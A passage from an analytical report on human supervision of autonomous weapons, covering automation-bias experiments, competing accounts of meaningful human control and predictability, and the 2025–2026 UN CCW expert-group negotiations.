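The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its advice was random. They could not find out, because the experimenters never revealed the right answers. An operator of single-use munitions with no data link is in much the same position. The robot's appearance made little difference. People gave in 67.9% of the time to a talking humanoid and 65.1% of the time to a machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

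Differences in how the researchers counted partly explain the gap between these results and West Point's, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. People probably also defer most when they can't check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide, while in the robot experiment they had to rely on their memory of a glimpse. Those who gave in during the robot experiment had also been less confident from the start.

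Cadets can also be swayed on questions with no checkable answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command simulation. The cadets then faced a written dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the civilians' expense, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, although with only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. The cadets may have been deferring to advice in general, in which case a second opinion from a human would not solve the problem.

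### What these experiments leave out

None of the participants were in danger. The cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes and earned a tiny amount of course credit, whereas an air defence crew may watch a quiet screen for weeks and then have seconds to act. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. It is also unclear in which direction fear would change the results, since the Patriot crews deferred to their system under threat and the Vincennes crew misread theirs.

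The aircraft and robot experiments probably make supervision look better than it would be in service, partly because the machInes' advice was bad about half the time. A fielded weapon might err once in thousands of cases. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people are more likely to over-rely on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People can therefore supervise a weapon less well when it is more reliable.

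The other limitation is that people in all these experiments were given advice and asked for a decision. A person on the loop must interrupt a weapon that is already acting, often without being prompted to, and fails by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such failures, so the best military evidence on automation bias covers people who approve strikes, and we can learn very little from it about people who are supposed to stop them.

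### Remedies

A better display would have addressed a known problem on the Vincennes, and the Navy's review recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. More generally, the experiments suggest that the screen should give supervisors evidence they can check for themselves, such as the video, the track and the transponder reply, as well as the software's verdict. But a supervisor with only 3 seconds won't read an explanation of an AI's reasoning, and Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that displays meant to provide one add complexity and can compromise control.

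Training probably helps, though the West Point result is only suggestive. The training has to cover what might go wrong, and the Patriot officers had plenty of training, but mostly for a different kind of attack. Skills also fade when a machine does the work, and *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, a 2026 journal editorial, lists skill decay among the risks of autonomous systems. Planting false targets in exercises can keep supervisors alert by making errors less rare, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans.

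Giving each person fewer weapons buys time, and the effect is larger than it looks. If each weapon proposes two attacks an hour and a proper check takes 3 minutes, one person could in theory keep up with ten weapons. But proposals arrive irregularly, so a queue forms. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times s,$$

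where $\rho$ is the share of the time the supervisor is busy and $s$ is the average length of a check.

| Weapons per person | Share of time busy | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes |

A drone that must wait for a supervisor's approval may run out of fuel or lose its target, while one that attacks unless vetoed may do so before anyone has looked. The supervisor may also have other work. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the case of a fighter pilot who also manages a team of drones and, in the rush, might miss a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as an enemy on a target list.

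Armies could also build in pauses, for example by making a drone stop and report after its first strike or before it enters a new area. In the fleet example, a pause after each drone's first attack would work like the one-attack limit, except that a person could then let the drone continue. Pauses are useless against an incoming missile, but they suit attacks on radars and depots, which will often still be there ten minutes later.

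Holbrook and colleagues also suggest pauses for thought, such as making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice or showing the advice only on request. Other researchers found that similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, but none of the experiments above tested them on decisions to kill. They may not work for such decisions, because participants in the aircraft and robot experiments already had to commit to their own answer before they heard the advice, and many still abandoned that answer.

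### When supervision reduces harm

A supervisor who stops wrongful attacks will also stop some proper ones. Let $p$ be the share of a weapon's proposed attacks that are wrongful, $c$ the share of those that the supervisor stops, and $b$ the share of proper attacks that she stops by mistake. If a wrongful attack does harm $H$ and a blocked proper one costs $M$, supervision reduces harm when

$$p\,c\,H > (1-p)\,b\,M.$$

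If 1% of proposed attacks are wrongful, and a human supervisor stops half of those and 2% of the proper ones, she blocks about four proper attacks for every wrongful one. Supervision is then worthwhile if a wrongful attack is at least four times as bad as a missed proper one. That is almost certainly true for a munition hunting radars near a town. It may not be true for a ship under missile attack, because a missed interception could kill more people than a wrongful shot.

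Whether the supervisor can keep control depends on $c$, which can be high when she has minutes to spare, few weapons to watch, a source of information other than the software, a working link, and orders that let her refuse. If any of these is missing, $c$ can fall close to zero even though the arrangement looks the same on paper. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled.

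Fear of blame may discourage an operator from intervening. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people read about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Research on blame is mixed, and people reading a story may judge differently from a court martial. But an operator who expects the same reaction from her superiors has a reason to let the weapon continue.

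An army can measure how often its supervisors stop errors by planting errors in exercises run at the speed it expects in combat. If the supervisors stop none of 30 independent planted errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on $c$, the probability that they stop an error in those conditions. The army should then plan as though the weapons were unsupervised.

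## Meaningful human control and its dependence on predictability

A weapon that nobody can usefully supervise may still be under control if its users know well enough what it will do. How much they need to know depends on what control requires. Campaigners, diplomats and scholars have debated what it requires since 2013, mostly using the term "meaningful human control", and most accounts of the term rely partly on predictability.

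The following case helps compare these accounts. A commander sends a loitering munition to search a square twenty kilometres on each side for two models of enemy radar. The munition has one warhead, two hours of fuel and no radio link, so nobody can call it back.

### Where the phrase came from

According to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, the British weapons-law organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists three requirements from that paper. First, the people planning an attack must have adequate information about the area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why any specific object was suggested as a target.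 Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The commander meets the second requirement by launching the munition, and her army can hold her to the third. The first is a problem because nobody suggests a specific radar to her before the launch, and the munition finds one afterwards.

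Article 36 (2016) bases the standard on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not really have control. Article 36 admits that these premises leave a great deal open. It says "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to work out what kind of control is necessary, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would raise the same question.

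At a 2014 meeting in Geneva, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Some campaigners made the lack of such control part of their definition of the weapons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (2016), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, no fully autonomous weapon could meet the standard, whatever its users knew about it. Definitions based on what a weapon can do after activation leave open whether its users can have meaningful control over it.

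### Four accounts of control

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed the strictest version of meaningful human control in 2014. It requires a commander to have complete knowledge of what is happening in the target area and to be able to respond to any change there. She must also be mentally engaged in the attack, with enough time to think about the target and the likely harm. Finally, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The munition fails the first and last conditions. Horowitz and Scharre point out that most older weapons fail them too, because people using catapults lacked full awareness of the target area and nobody can call back a thrown rock.

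Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed a more flexible account. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, want a sufficient level of each of the following:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
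- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard, for the user and for the wider organisations behind the weapon

A munition that only matches signals against two models of radar can probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the commander's information may be good at launch and out of date 110 minutes later. For the third, Roff and Moyes allow a system or process to intervene instead of a human, so a timer might count, though it can't react to changes such as the arrival of a school bus.

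Roff and Moyes also say that a weapon must not move from one attack to another without a human order and a fresh legal judgement. Our munition has only one warhead, so it can't do this, but a reusable drone with four missiles could, depending on what counts as one attack. They accept that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects, and that the law sets no exact limit on its area or duration. An army could therefore call two hours of strikes over 400 square kilometres one attack. Roff and Moyes want a standard of human control partly to stop armies from stretching the word "attack" in this way.

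Horowitz and Scharre begin with how armed forces already use weapons and conclude that meaningful human control has three essential components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use. Horowitz and Scharre do not require an abort button. They count "fire and forget" weapons as controlled because trained operators clearly understand how these weapons will work in certain environments and what their limits are.

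By this account, the commander controls the munition if she sends it over a desert where she has good information about what is near any radar. Over a city, she probably doesn't know enough to tell whether the strike will be lawful, so she would not control the same munition there.

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on "guidance control", the idea from the free will debate that, roughly, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it was their own and responded to reasons. The paper sets two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition is that the outcome is always traceable to at least one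 person involved in designing or operating the system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the account as also requiring that this person understood the system's capabilities.

Suppose one of the radars stands in a hospital courtyard. The commander has a strong moral reason not to hit it, but the munition responds only to radar signals, so it does not track that reason. If her planners have kept the munition away from every hospital, the planners and the munition together do track it. This suggests applying the tracking condition to the people and the munition as a whole. The tracing condition may fail, even though the commander signed the order, if nobody told her that the munition can mistake a civilian weather radar for a target.

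An operator with a working abort button could fail both conditions if she didn't understand the weapon and its behaviour didn't reflect anything she cared about. The account therefore gives more weight to how well the weapon's behaviour fits human reasons than to whether anyone can interrupt it.

### From control to predictability

When Horowitz and Scharre say that people can control a weapon they cannot recall, they rely on those people knowing what it will do. The full argument has four steps:

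1. People control a use of force only if they can foresee, well enough, what their act will cause.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, or the time and place of the strike.
3. Her foresight must therefore come from how predictable the weapon is in its setting, and from limits set beforehand.
4. So the less anyone can intervene after launch, the more predictable the weapon has to be in that setting.

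*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes the second step as a core problem with these weapons. Much of the third step comes from Article 36, which says that predictability links a commander's intent to the likely outcomes, and that it depends more on how a weapon interacts with its environment than on the weapon itself. In environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer search makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces control.

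Some invented numbers show how limits can replace intervention. Suppose that civilian radars which match the target profile, and which nobody knew about, come on the air in the square at random, once every 20 hours on average. Let $a$ be the share of the square that the munition searches, $t$ the hours it searches, and $c$ the chance that a supervisor recognises such a radar and calls off the strike. If the munition would otherwise attack the radar, the risk of a wrongful strike is roughly

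$$\left(1-e^{-at/20}\right)(1-c).$$

| Arrangement | Risk of a wrongful strike |
|---|---|
| Whole square, two hours, no link | 9.5% |
| Whole square, forty minutes, no link | 3.3% |
| A quarter of the square, two hours, no link | 2.5% |
| Whole square, two hours, supervisor catches three in four | 2.4% |

Losing the supervisor raises the risk fourfold. Searching only a quarter of the area brings the risk almost back to its original level, but the munition will then miss real radars in the other three-quarters.

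### Does the argument hold?

A live veto delays the commander's need to predict but doesn't remove it, so it is not the counterexample to the first step that it seems to be. If the munition had a link and had to wait for her approval, she would hardly need to know in advance which objects it would propose, since she would see each one before anything happened. But she would still need to foresee what her approval would cause.

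The veto also depends on a narrower kind of predictability. The munition must wait for a decision every time, obey every refusal, and do something known in advance if the link fails. The veto helps only if the supervisor has the time and information to use it. The fourth step should therefore refer to intervention that works, since a veto nobody can use does not justify fielding a less predictable weapon.

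Predictability is also not enough for control, because people can use a predictable weapon carelessly. A commander might know which signals attract the munition but still send it over an airport without checking a map. Roff and Moyes say that the technology's qualities alone cannot ensure control, since the user also has to understand the context and which outcomes to avoid.

Accountability may remain a problem even when the user is careful. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagines a trained, well-informed operator who deploys a well-tested and largely predictable weapon, which then unexpectedly does something that seriously violates the laws of war. Investigators can identify who was supposed to be in control, but Crootof argues that international criminal law could hold no one liable because nobody acted wilfully. If she is right, an army could satisfy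 Horowitz and Scharre's three components without anyone being criminally liable for the violation. She proposes making states pay for such harms through a system of "war torts".

A more basic objection is that commanders rarely foresee individual outcomes, whether they use artillery or soldiers. In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, a commander sends a squad into a building to kill enemy fighters. She doesn't choose whom they shoot, yet few people would say she has lost control.

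One reply is that the first step requires her to foresee the range of possible results, not which one will happen. Boulanin and colleagues say that a user needs "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them as the law requires. If every matching radar in the square is a lawful target with no civilians near it, she doesn't need to know which one the munition will hit, so the second step is less worrying than it sounds.

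The other reply is that soldiers can make some judgements that their commander cannot make for them. A soldier who finds a family in the building can hold her fire. Article 36 argues that machines don't apply legal rules, and only carry out a process whose results a human commander has to anticipate. A commander therefore needs less foresight to send a squad than to send a munition. I find this reply better because it explains why people accept unpredictability from soldiers that would worry them in a weapon. It would be weaker if weapons became good at recognising reasons not to strike.

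Finally, control may belong to an institution rather than to any one user. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, examines how armed forces operate in practice and argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Nayak and colleagues summarise her as saying that control is spread across a targeting cycle, not located at a trigger. In a planned air strike, for instance, staff officers, lawyers and commanders may choose the target days before the flight. The pilot carries out their decision, and sensors find the exact spot.

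This describes large armed forces more realistically than any version of the argument that requires one person to foresee everything. But an institution can have all the relevant knowledge without anyone foreseeing the strike. An intelligence officer may know that there is a weather radar in the square, an engineer may know that the munition misclassifies weather radars as military ones, and the commander who launches it may know neither. Article 36 says that knowledge of the outcome sought, the weapon and the context must come together at some point, so that someone can make an informed judgement. Roff and Moyes add that orders from higher levels of command cannot replace control over the individual attack.

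A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these objections. If the acceptable risk stays the same, an army that gives up the ability to intervene effectively has to compensate with a better-understood weapon, a simpler setting or tighter limits, and someone has to bring the relevant knowledge together before launch.

### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the supervision

Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control measure. The first restricts the weapon's use, including its task, its types of target, where and for how long it operates, and its effects. It also provides for deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. The second controls the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out during the operation. The third lets people supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

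The first kind of measure is the easiest to apply to the munition, since engineers can program in the two radar models, the boundary and the two-hour limit. An army could control the setting by choosing open desert or sea, but it could hardly keep everyone out of 400 square kilometres of farmland for two hours. The third kind requires a radio link, which jamming may cut. When an army can't use one kind of measure, it has to rely more on the others.

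At a 2019 workshop in Stockholm, experts disagreed about why these measures are necessary. Some thought they compensated for technical weaknesses that better weapons might overcome, so that users would eventually need less control during an attack. Others thought the law requires people to make certain judgements however good the weapon is. Both groups still accepted all three kinds of measure as a minimum. That makes the list a better basis for agreement than a definition of "meaningful", though it includes no standard for how much of each measure is enough.

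The second group raises an objection that predictability alone doesn't resolve. Suppose each possible strike would probably kill one civilian. Destroying a radar that protects the enemy's main air base might justify that, while destroying one used only for training might not. Even if the commander is nearly certain that the munition will hit a radar of the right model, she can't weigh the military advantage against the expected death without knowing which radar it will hit. She would have to limit the search to places where civilian harm is very unlikely, or to radars of about the same military value.

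### Is the phrase too vague?

Crootof shows how widely interpretations of "meaningful human control" can differ. Three states could each truthfully say they support it, yet one might require human approval of every action, another only a veto, and the third might consider the original programming enough. The first would reject our munition, the second would reject it until someone added a link, and the third would accept it as it is.

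She nevertheless sees an advantage in the vagueness. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle, such as the right to life, and work out the details later. A flexible standard can also rule out extreme cases while leaving room for unforeseen technology. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement, though he too recommends adopting a version of it.

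Crootof argues that no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken the existing rules that protect civilians. A strict standard that led a commander to send a crewed bomber instead of a precision-guided munition could endanger the crew and kill more civilians, since the munition may be more accurate. This is a strong argument against treating control as valuable regardless of the consequences. How often this argument would favour an autonomous weapon depends on error rates that armies mostly haven't established or published.

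### Command, and mindful control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command. They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Many Western armed forces instead follow "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues think mission command will suit people who direct increasingly autonomous machines.

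Their criticism applies to the strictest accounts but not to Horowitz and Scharre's, which already allows for weapons that nobody steers after launch. Mission command also depends on trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. An order to "suppress air defences" leaves a subordinate more freedom than an order to hit two models of radar, so a commander who gave the broader order to a machine would need to know more about how the machine would use that freedom. The change of term therefore makes predictability more important.

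Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, keeps "control" but wants it to be "mindful". He objects that an army could have every mechanism of meaningful control without anyone being obliged to use it, like a kill switch that nobody touches. A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness or bias is affecting her judgement. The weapon's interface could help, for instance by making her check other sources for civilians before she can approve an attack. (Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has similarly proposed "meaningful human deliberation".)

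This standard addresses careless use, which predictability does not. It helps much less once our munition is in the air, because without a communications link even the most attentive commander can't act on what she notices. Holland Michel also says that a mindful act can't be rushed, which is hard to apply to a ship's crew with three seconds to stop a missile. The standard could apply to the crew's earlier decision to switch the defences to automatic, but that decision would rely on what they could predict at the time. He calls mindfulness measurable and suggests that investigators ask whether the user was attentive and whether she trusted the machine uncritically. These questions are useful after an accident, but an army would still need a way to answer them.

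### Putting a number on control

Nayak and colleagues have tried to measure meaningful human control for cyber weapons, which attack computer systems. They give each weapon between 0 and 1 for how well the state understands it ($U$), can predict its actions ($P$) and can override it ($O$), how much time there is to intervene ($T$), and how well others can audit it afterwards ($A$). The total is

$$0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.$$

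They then set a pass mark that rises with the probability that a target is civilian. At a probability of 85%, the pass mark is 0.875. The eleven real cyber operations they scored were all well below that, between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with careful governance scored 0.91.

The low scores seem fairly robust, since every operation fell short on all five measures and so would fail under any choice of weights. Only the imaginary system passed, and that result is much weaker. Nayak and colleagues report that when they had a large language model rate the same cases in three separate runs, every run scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. They also describe the weights as illustrative, and they designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set better ones but did not convene it.

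The weights matter most when one weapon is easy to predict and another is easy to stop. Suppose the munition scores 1 for understanding, 0.8 for prediction and 0 for the rest, because it has no link and sends back no record. A second drone scores 0.4 for understanding and 0.2 for prediction, because nobody understands well how it picks its targets, but 1 for the rest, because it has an excellent link and keeps full records.

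| Weights for $U$, $P$, $O$, $T$, $A$ | Predictable munition, no link | Unpredictable drone, live link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The drone scores higher than the munition with the original weights but lower with the second set, which is no less plausible. Choosing the weights means deciding how far predictability can replace human intervention. A panel of experts could give their views on that trade-off, but only tests of both weapons under realistic supervision and jamming could show which one hits fewer unintended targets.

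## Whether the law requires predictability, and what states have agreed

Unless the law sets a minimum, armies can decide how far predictability may replace human intervention. No treaty on the conduct of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, but many lawyers argue that a commander breaks existing law if she uses a weapon without being able to foresee what it will do. Governments spent three years in Geneva debating how much of that view to put in writing.

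### The argument from existing law

The argument starts from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. An attack is unlawful if the attackers cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires.
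2. They can limit those effects, and judge whether they are lawful, only if they can foresee them well enough.
3. Some autonomous weapons, in some settings, prevent their users from foreseeing the effects well enough.
4. Using those weapons in those settings is therefore already unlawful.

The first premise comes almost directly from the treaty. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC considers the ban on indiscriminate attacks part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

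The second premise needs more support, because Article 51(4) doesn't mention foresight. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a delegate speaking for Utrecht University and an Asia-Pacific law institute argued on 2 September 2026 that the duty to take precautions and the rule of proportionality both presume that attackers can foresee an attack's effects. The delegate therefore called predictability "an implicit operational necessity", although no treaty names it.

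An attacker can foresee the effects of an attack well enough without foreseeing them in detail. If a munition searches for enemy warships in a stretch of sea with no other vessels, its user may not know which ship it will hit, but she has limited the effects by choosing a place where she knows everything within reach is a lawful target.

This is also why the third premise can be true of a weapon in one place and false in another. The same munition over a busy fishing ground might hit a trawler. The conclusion therefore rules out particular uses of a weapon, and rules out the weapon altogether only if nobody could direct it or limit its effects in any realistic setting. Lawyers often cite the German V-2 rocket of 1944 as an example, because it could barely be relied on to hit a city.

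Few governments reject the conclusion in this form. In the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, delegates provisionally agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Governments disagree much more about how much foresight is enough and who must have it.

### How much foresight, and whose

The law sets no numerical limit on the risk of hitting a civilian object by mistake. In the earlier example of a munition searching for enemy radars, the risk of hitting an unknown civilian radar was 9.5% over the whole square and 2.5% over a quarter of it. No article of the Protocol settles whether 9.5% is too much. Lawyers disagree about whether proportionality covers this risk, because it mostly concerns the side effects of hitting the right target, not mistakes about what the target is.

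The duty to take feasible precautions is more helpful here. If the commander could have cut the risk to a quarter by searching a smaller area, at little disadvantage, she probably had to. If the enemy's only dangerous radar could have been anywhere in the square, she has a better case for searching all of it. Her alternatives may matter more than the percentage.

A court would also judge her by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, not by how the attack turned out. This standard is fair to a commander who relied on good tests and was unlucky, but it could also reward ignorance. If the army never tested the munition over towns, the commander has no figures showing that it performs badly there. She might then be innocent, while the people who skipped the tests are far from the attack.

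The duty to call off an attack that proves unlawful raises a similar difficulty, because a munition with no radio link can't transmit evidence that its target is civilian. The munition may strike two hours after launch. That weakens any comparison with artillery shells, which are lawful and also can't be recalled, but which land within a minute or two, while the gunner's information is still fresh. The December draft left this unsettled by letting states choose between timely deactivation and a mechanism such as self-destruction.

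The December draft states that IHL imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". This partly answers another possible argument, that foresight is unnecessary if the weapon itself distinguishes tanks from buses better than soldiers do. Because the obligations fall on people, a person can use the weapon's good record as evidence, but she still has to make the judgement.

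It is less clear who that person is. The Protocol refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", while the December draft refers to "those responsible for their use". Both phrases could cover everyone in a headquarters, so neither solves the earlier problem of knowledge being split among several officers.

### Weapons reviews

Lawyers can catch some of these problems before anyone launches the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires each member state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. (The campaign organisation Article 36 took its name from this provision.)

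Reviewers of the radar-hunting munition would first check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They would then ask whether its users could direct it at military targets and limit its effects in the conditions where the army wants to use it. If the answer depends on the conditions, they can approve the munition with restrictions, such as a minimum distance from airports.

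They can't answer the second question without evidence about how the munition behaves, so a legal review is only as reliable as the tests that produce that evidence.

States review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. On 2 September, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol had developed effective reviews, while some members had no procedure. The December draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Sharing might improve the weaker procedures, but it wouldn't let outsiders check whether a particular approval was justified.

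Software updates make legal reviews harder. The December draft called for a new review when a change had a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material", a term more familiar to legal reviewers, and the chair adopted it. An army that retrained its software every two weeks would have to decide 26 times a year whether the change was material. Because retraining can have side effects, engineers would have to test each new version before lawyers could decide whether it needed a new review.

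The rule also applies only when someone changes the weapon. If the enemy starts putting decoys that imitate radars on hospital roofs, a use that the reviewers approved may become unlawful even though the software has not changed.

### How the word "predictability" entered and left the UN texts

The expert group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version had much of the substance of predictability but not the word. As well as banning weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, it called on states to do the following:

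- ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time
- make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or something similar, or do both
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects"

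Acheson (2026) records in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in an online consultation on 28 January noticed that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing. The chair added them and explainability to the draft he circulated in July, where paragraph 39(c) required all four in how the weapons operate. The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph because it considered that this requirement and the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate, now paragraph 32, together put the law on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

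In the final week of talks, which began on 31 August, many delegations defended the four terms. Spain's delegate called predictability, explainability and traceability "cornerstones" of compliance with the law. Ukraine's delegate said the paragraph was common sense, because any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable weapon.

Singapore's delegate noted that the United Arab Emirates and several others kept asking how predictable a weapon had to be, and joined France and Australia in requesting a qualifier such as "adequately". The qualifier would have made clear that the paragraph did not demand perfect prediction, but the required level would still have been vague.

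Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meanings. She also warned that "traceable" was likely to mislead. Diplomats might take it to mean that an attack can be traced to a responsible person, while engineers use it to mean that the data and logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed.

The Utrecht delegate thought that the group could delete paragraph 39(c) and keep its substance by adding a duty to keep operational logs. Paragraph 32 already covered predictability, the delegate argued, because predictability means the ability to anticipate effects. Other paragraphs covered reliability through testing, and explainability by requiring that people understand the weapon's use and effects. Only traceability was not yet covered, and the logs would provide it.

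On 3 September, the chair's draft still contained the four terms. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed legal terms, and he added explanations in response. He had deleted a different paragraph, against manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL, because some delegations found "shall" too much like a treaty and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

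The group adopted its report early on 5 September, but the official date is the 4th because the diplomats had stopped the clock. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted text dropped the four terms and the references to ethical considerations and to design and development, and narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL.

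Evidence that the other provisions remained in the adopted text is less direct. According to the United Nations transcript, a few hours before the adoption Turkey's delegate listed paragraph 32 among those the group had agreed so far, and gave her government's interpretation of paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters.

| Provision in an earlier draft | In the report of 4 September |
|---|---|
| No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Very probably kept, since Turkey treated it as agreed that evening |
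| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Gone, according to Human Rights Watch |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system alone | Probably kept in some form, judging by Turkey's comments |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Uncertain, though Human Rights Watch does not list it as a deletion |
| No manufacture or acquisition of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed it on 3 September |

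A week later, Austria's delegate complained about "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair called the report monumental and said its safety measures were still based on a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

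### What the deletion changes

If the Utrecht delegate was right, states lost little by deleting the word "predictability", since a commander still may not use a weapon whose effects she can't anticipate. But paragraph 32 concerns the effects of an attack, while paragraph 39(c) concerned how the weapon itself identifies, selects and engages targets.

Suppose a neural network recognises warships in a way that its makers do not understand. In an empty stretch of sea, its users might still be able to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, in which case paragraph 32 would allow it. Paragraph 39(c) might have directed the state to improve or reject the software before deployment. Without that paragraph, more of the burden falls on the officer who chooses the place and time of the attack, even though she may know less about the software than anyone else involved.

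The loss of traceability could matter more. If a munition with no radio link hits a bus and keeps no record, investigators may be unable to tell whether the software made an error, an enemy deceived it, or somebody set the wrong search area. A ban on effects that users can't anticipate is hard to enforce if nobody can find out afterwards what they could have anticipated. The December draft required states to have ways of investigating incidents, but didn't require the weapon to keep a log.

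The report is not binding. It lists elements that a future agreement might contain, so negotiators can still bring the four terms back.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the group works. The conference meets every five years and decides by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

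NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Delegates announced a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that in 2028 the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

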